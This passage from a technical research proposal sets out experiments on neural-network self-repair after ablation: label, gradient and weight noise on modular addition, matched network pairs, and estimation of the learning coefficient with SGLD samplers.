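A single zero ablation disturbs a component by an uncontrolled amount and usually changes the final normalisation too. A better method turns the primary component down in several steps, towards the value it takes on a matched input with a different answer. This puts the disturbance on the dose scale that Ahmad and colleagues introduced. If several components carry the signal, the experimenter should turn them down together. In models with two core neurons, Ahmad and colleagues found that small disturbances to both moved some later components by more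 than the sum of the two separate responses. When only one core neuron is disturbed, the other still carries part of the signal and hides some of the effect.

The experimenter should then repeat the measurement with the divisor held at its normal value, as Rushing and Nanda suggest in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. The difference between the two results is the effect of normalisation. Gong and colleagues found that freezing normalisation made the signal from GPT-2 small's backup heads clearer.

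Conditional co-ablation can then identify the backups, and its results don't depend much on the exact measure of effect size. When Gong and colleagues replaced their weighted measure with a plain squared distance, the ROC-AUC for the known backups fell only from 0.941 to 0.905.

Direct effects on the logits are a less reliable guide in earlier layers. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this is why previous studies found compensating components only in late layers. In a small network, researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the total effect of removing each component, both with and without the primary component present.

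To compare networks, researchers should divide the total repair over all test inputs by the total direct effect lost. Doubling all of a network's logits doesn't change this ratio, and inputs with almost no direct effect can't distort it. Researchers should also report backups and counterweights separately, because a change in training could increase one and reduce the other.

### Separating noise in the data from noise in training

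In his exchange with Murfet, Tan proposed adding noise to a task that networks can grok. If messy data causes self-repair, networks should learn more self-repair on the noisy version. Modular addition suits this test because it has few possible inputs, for example only 3,481 pairs of numbers modulo 59.

An experiment could add noise as *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) does, by replacing the answers to a fixed share of the training problems with random wrong ones. But that study's network has a single hidden layer, so no later component could respond to damage. To allow self-repair, the new experiment's network needs at least two layers that add to a running sum, as in a transformer. The wrong answers should also change at every step, because the SGD penalty would disappear if the network memorised them.

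Adding noise to the answers changes two things at once. The best prediction becomes less certain, and the gradients vary more from batch to batch. Because modular addition has so few inputs, researchers can vary the two separately:

| | Exact gradient | Noisy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Clean answers | All training sums at every step | The exact gradient plus noise from a noisy batch |
| Noisy answers | All training sums, with averaged answers | Random batches with fresh wrong answers |

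If 10% of the training answers are wrong, the averaged target assigns probability 0.9 to the right answer and divides the other 0.1 among the 58 wrong ones. Training on these targets gives the same gradient as averaging over infinitely many noisy copies of the data, so the network learns from noisy data without any batch noise.

Small batches of clean data can't provide the opposite case, because each example's gradient shrinks as the network learns to fit it. Instead, the experimenter can add the noise directly:

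$$g = \nabla L_{\text{clean}} + \left(\nabla \ell_{B}^{\text{noisy}} - \nabla L_{\text{noisy}}\right)$$

The term in brackets is the difference between one noisy batch's gradient and the exact gradient for noisy answers. It averages to zero, so the network still learns the clean task, but its updates are as noisy as they would be with noisy answers.

A version with squared error separates the two effects even more sharply. If each target $y$ has a fresh error $\varepsilon$ with an average of zero and a variance of $\sigma^2$, the expected loss of a prediction $f$ is

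$$\mathbb{E}\,(y + \varepsilon - f)^2 = (y - f)^2 + \sigma^2$$

The target noise only adds a constant to the expected loss, so training with exact gradients gives identical networks on clean and noisy targets. Any difference that appears with random batches must come from gradient noise.

Wrong answers test only part of Tan's idea, because they don't remove any signal that the network could recover. To test the rest, researchers could show each of the two numbers twice and blank out each copy 10% of the time. A network that reads only one copy of each number can work out 81% of the sums, while one that can use either copy can work out 98%. With 16 patterns of blanks for each sum, there are about 56,000 inputs in all, few enough that the experimenter can still calculate exact gradients by weighting each pattern by its probability.

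### Adding noise to the weights

Another set of networks should learn from clean data with noise in their weights. At each step, the experimenter shifts every weight by a small random amount, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. If the shifts are independent and have a variance of $\sigma^2$, the average loss is approximately

$$L(\theta) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2 L(\theta)$$

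Adding small random noise to the weights during training in effect penalises the total curvature of the loss, so it directly favours solutions that tolerate small weight changes. This experiment would show whether that preference is enough to produce self-repair. In the identity network that Arditi and colleagues studied, weight noise would favour layers that don't stretch or shrink the input, however unevenly the label noise is spread, whereas SGD noise can make one layer stretch what another shrinks.

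*Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) shows that training with such noise is practical. It also examines sharpness-aware minimisation, which shifts the weights in the direction that raises the loss fastest. This method can find noise-tolerant solutions too, but its gradients vanish when the shifts are strong. Changing the strength of the shifts during training made networks trained with either method more tolerant of noise.

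Noise in the weights is roughly analogous to mutations in a genome. Murfet and Troiani mention a suggestion that evolution under noise tends to produce error-correcting codes and modularity.

Researchers would have to measure repair after ablation as well as tolerance of weight noise, because a network can tolerate weight noise without having backups. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) shows how this can happen in networks of simple threshold units. Using $r$ copies of each unit divides the effective noise on a unit's input by $r$, but multiplying the weights by $r$ and adjusting the thresholds gives the same margin without any copies.

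### Making the comparison fair

Too much label noise prevents the network from learning the task. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), accuracy on new sums fell from over 99.9% with clean labels to under 1% with 30% wrong labels. In *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026), a different learning method solved modular addition almost perfectly using features from networks trained with 16% wrong labels. Features learned with 32% wrong labels worked less well. The experiment should therefore start with low noise levels and keep only those at which the network still answers clean test sums correctly.

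Even then, noisy data may make the task harder, which could itself change the network's robustness. *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025) found that a network trained on an easier task tolerated weight noise much better than one trained on a harder task. Comparing networks at equal loss on clean test sums reduces this problem. If the networks differ in confidence, the experimenter can multiply all the logits by a constant, which changes the loss but not the share of repair.

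The networks also need time to drift after they reach that loss. In the one-dimensional identity network, the gap between the squared weights halves about every 1,700 steps with one example per batch. With 100 examples per batch, the gradient noise has a hundredth of the variance, so halving the gap takes about 170,000 steps. A shorter run could miss the effect of SGD noise. Researchers should therefore compare networks both when they first reach the same loss and long afterwards.

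The experiments also need a baseline network trained on clean data, because such a network may already tolerate damage. In one modular addition network, McCracken and colleagues multiplied the weights attached to groups of neurons by random factors, typically changing them by about a fifth to a quarter, and the loss stayed stable. Two of the groups had four neurons each, and removing either group barely changed the accuracy.

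Each condition needs many random starts. If the share of repair typically varies by 0.1 between starts, researchers need about 16 starts per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 between two conditions, and about 63 for a difference of 0.05. They should use the same starting weights in every condition. They should also use plain SGD first, because the theory covers it, and could then repeat the experiment with AdamW, which is closer to how developers train language models.

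### What the results would show

If blanked inputs increase repair even with exact gradients, this would support Tan's explanation, because batch noise could not have caused the increase. If only noisy answers increase repair, the network more likely learns it because it needs to limit its confidence. Either result would show that noisy data can be enough to produce self-repair, but not that language models learn it from messy text.

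Blanked inputs could also produce tolerance without self-repair. For example, the first layer could read whichever copy is available, but the network might still fail when an experimenter removes part of that layer. That result would count against the idea that mechanisms for handling corrupt inputs also protect against ablation.

If gradient noise changes the amount of repair even with clean answers, SGD has a bias that doesn't depend on predicting noisy data. This would fit Murfet's broader bet on an inductive bias, but wouldn't show that degeneracy is the cause, because natural dropout could also explain the result. To test the natural dropout explanation, researchers could limit the rare largest updates and increase the ordinary noise to compensate. A fall in repair would suggest that occasional breaks matter more than constant small disturbances. Recording each component's contribution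 during training would show whether such breaks occur.

If repair is about the same in every condition, noise probably isn't its main cause. Repair could instead come from the architecture, from the order in which the network learns things, or from a bias that gradient descent has even without noise. Measuring repair before training would help, because any repair already present can't have been learned.

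If only the networks with dropout learn repair, the measurements can detect it, but the other sources of noise aren't enough to produce it on this task. They might still be enough in language models. GPT-2 small's backup heads are also useful on ordinary text, while a network that learns only modular addition may have no other use for a backup. A follow-up could train the network on two tasks that share a component.

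### Comparing two networks that compute the same function

Researchers could test Murfet's claim about degeneracy more directly by comparing a network that repairs itself with one that computes the same function but does not. If self-repair is a form of error correction that lowers the learning coefficient $\lambda$, the self-repairing network should have the lower value. In 2024, Murfet said nobody had done this, and no published test seems to have appeared since.

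The closest later work, *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026), compares two ways of doing modular addition. One stores a separate set of scores for each sum, and the other applies one rule to all of them. Modulo 5, there are 25 sums, each with five scores, one for each possible answer. Adding the same amount to all five scores doesn't change the prediction, so the stored scores can change the predictions in $25 \times 4 = 100$ independent ways. The shared rule can change them in only four. The learning coefficients are half these numbers, 50 and 2, although the two methods make identical predictions.

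Lžičař measured the same numbers of independent changes in trained networks. However, the number for one network was 100 when all its weights could change freely and four when only changes that preserved the shared rule counted. The two networks therefore need the same architecture, the same adjustable weights and the same prior for a fair test of self-repair.

Lžičař also proves that $\lambda$ stays the same whenever a parameter is split into two copies and only their sum matters, as in the earlier example of two heads. The study doesn't test self-repair.

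Researchers could build an exactly matched pair of transformers with Tracr, a tool that turns short programs into transformer weights. Lžičař used it to compile two different programs for recognising a pair of neighbouring symbols, and they gave the same answers at all 98 output positions across all binary sequences of one to four symbols. In a new pair, one program could contain a working backup and the other a disconnected component of the same size.

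But this comparison may show very little difference. In the earlier example where either of two copies is enough, the backup leaves $\lambda$ at 1/2 and changes only the multiplicity. With a million examples, the standard estimate of $\lambda$ would be about 0.42 with the backup and 0.50 with the idle spare. If the whole network has a $\lambda$ of 100, that difference is less than a thousandth of the total.

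The theory predicts a clearer result if a second task already requires the backup to be accurate, because the two components' combined $\lambda$ then falls from 1 to 1/2 when the backup can replace the primary component. Researchers could first vary only the weights of these two components. They would then have to vary all the weights, because the parts that detect the missing signal and switch to the backup may raise $\lambda$ enough to cancel this reduction.

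A lower $\lambda$ in the self-repairing network would show that the Bayesian posterior eventually favours it, but not that SGD does. To test SGD, researchers would need to train many networks from random starts and check how often they learn the solution with the lower $\lambda$. Equal $\lambda$ values would count against Murfet's argument for that kind of repair. They wouldn't rule out a preference for wider valleys, because partial repair can widen a valley without changing $\lambda$. Measuring how much random weight changes raise the loss would help detect such widening.

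Some evidence already links $\lambda$ to tolerance of weight errors in language models. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) found that estimates of $\lambda$ in Pythia models correlate closely with how well the models withstand compression, including quantisation. It doesn't show whether models with lower estimates repair themselves more after an ablation.

### Estimating the learning coefficient

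Nobody can calculate $\lambda$ exactly for most networks, so researchers estimate it by sampling weights near the trained ones, $w_0$. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}\,[L_n(w)] - L_n(w_0)\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $L_n$ is the average loss over them, and $\beta$ is usually $1/\log n$. The average is over weights $w$ sampled in proportion to $e^{-n\beta L_n(w)}$, with a penalty that keeps them close to $w_0$. With a million examples, $n\beta$ is about 72,000. If the loss of the sampled weights is on average 0.001 higher than the loss at $w_0$, the estimate is about 72.

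In the earlier one-parameter examples, where the excess loss is $w^2$ or $w^4$, $n\beta$ times its average over the samples is 1/2 or 1/4 respectively, which is the correct value of $\lambda$. Counting the directions in which the loss curves upwards would miss the $w^4$ case, because $w^4$ has no curvature at zero. Murfet's argument depends on such higher powers, so testing it requires sampling.

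The usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It starts at $w_0$ and repeatedly changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = -\frac{\epsilon}{2}\left(n\beta\,\nabla \ell_{B}(w) + \gamma\,(w-w_0)\right) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\xi$$

where $\epsilon$ is the step size, $\gamma$ is the strength of the pull back towards $w_0$, and $\xi$ is random noise. After an initial period, the experimenter records the loss at each step and takes the average.

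The method assumes that $w_0$ is a local minimum. If training stopped too early, the sampler may find lower losses nearby, which makes the estimate too low or even negative. There is also no general proof that the sampler works for neural networks. In a degenerate landscape, the gradient can grow so fast away from the minimum that the sampler diverges.

In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) tested five samplers on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million parameters, for which the exact value of $\lambda$ is known. Every sampler could be accurate on average at some step size, but many runs of plain SGLD diverged at the step sizes that gave accurate averages. In a small language model, plain SGLD could also return plausible but wrong estimates without any obvious warning. The most effective sampler adjusts the step for each parameter according to recent gradients,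 and it fails visibly when the steps are too large.

The errors also depend on how degenerate the solution is. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that SGLD underestimated $\lambda$ at the most degenerate solutions but was accurate at less degenerate ones. The two adaptive samplers overestimated $\lambda$ at the less degenerate solutions. If the self-repairing network is more degenerate, either error could exaggerate the difference that Murfet's claim predicts. Researchers would therefore need to test the sampler on pairs of solutions whose difference in $\lambda$ they know.

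The settings must be chosen with similar care. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports that SGLD needed tuning to be numerically stable. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) chose its settings by matching estimates to the known answers for deep linear networks. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) ran eight chains of 4,000 steps, discarded the first 2,500 of each, and checked how the loss changed during sampling.

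That study also set $n\beta$ to 30, far below the 72,000 in the earlier example. A lower value lets the sampler reach weights with higher losses, so the estimate describes a wider neighbourhood of the solution. In the example where either copy is enough, lowering $n\beta$ from 72,000 to 30 reduces the expected estimate from 0.42 to 0.31, further from the true $\lambda$ of 0.5, but makes the backup easier to detect. Researchers should therefore compare the two networks in a matched pair at several values of $n\beta$ and check whether the difference persists as $n\beta$ grows.
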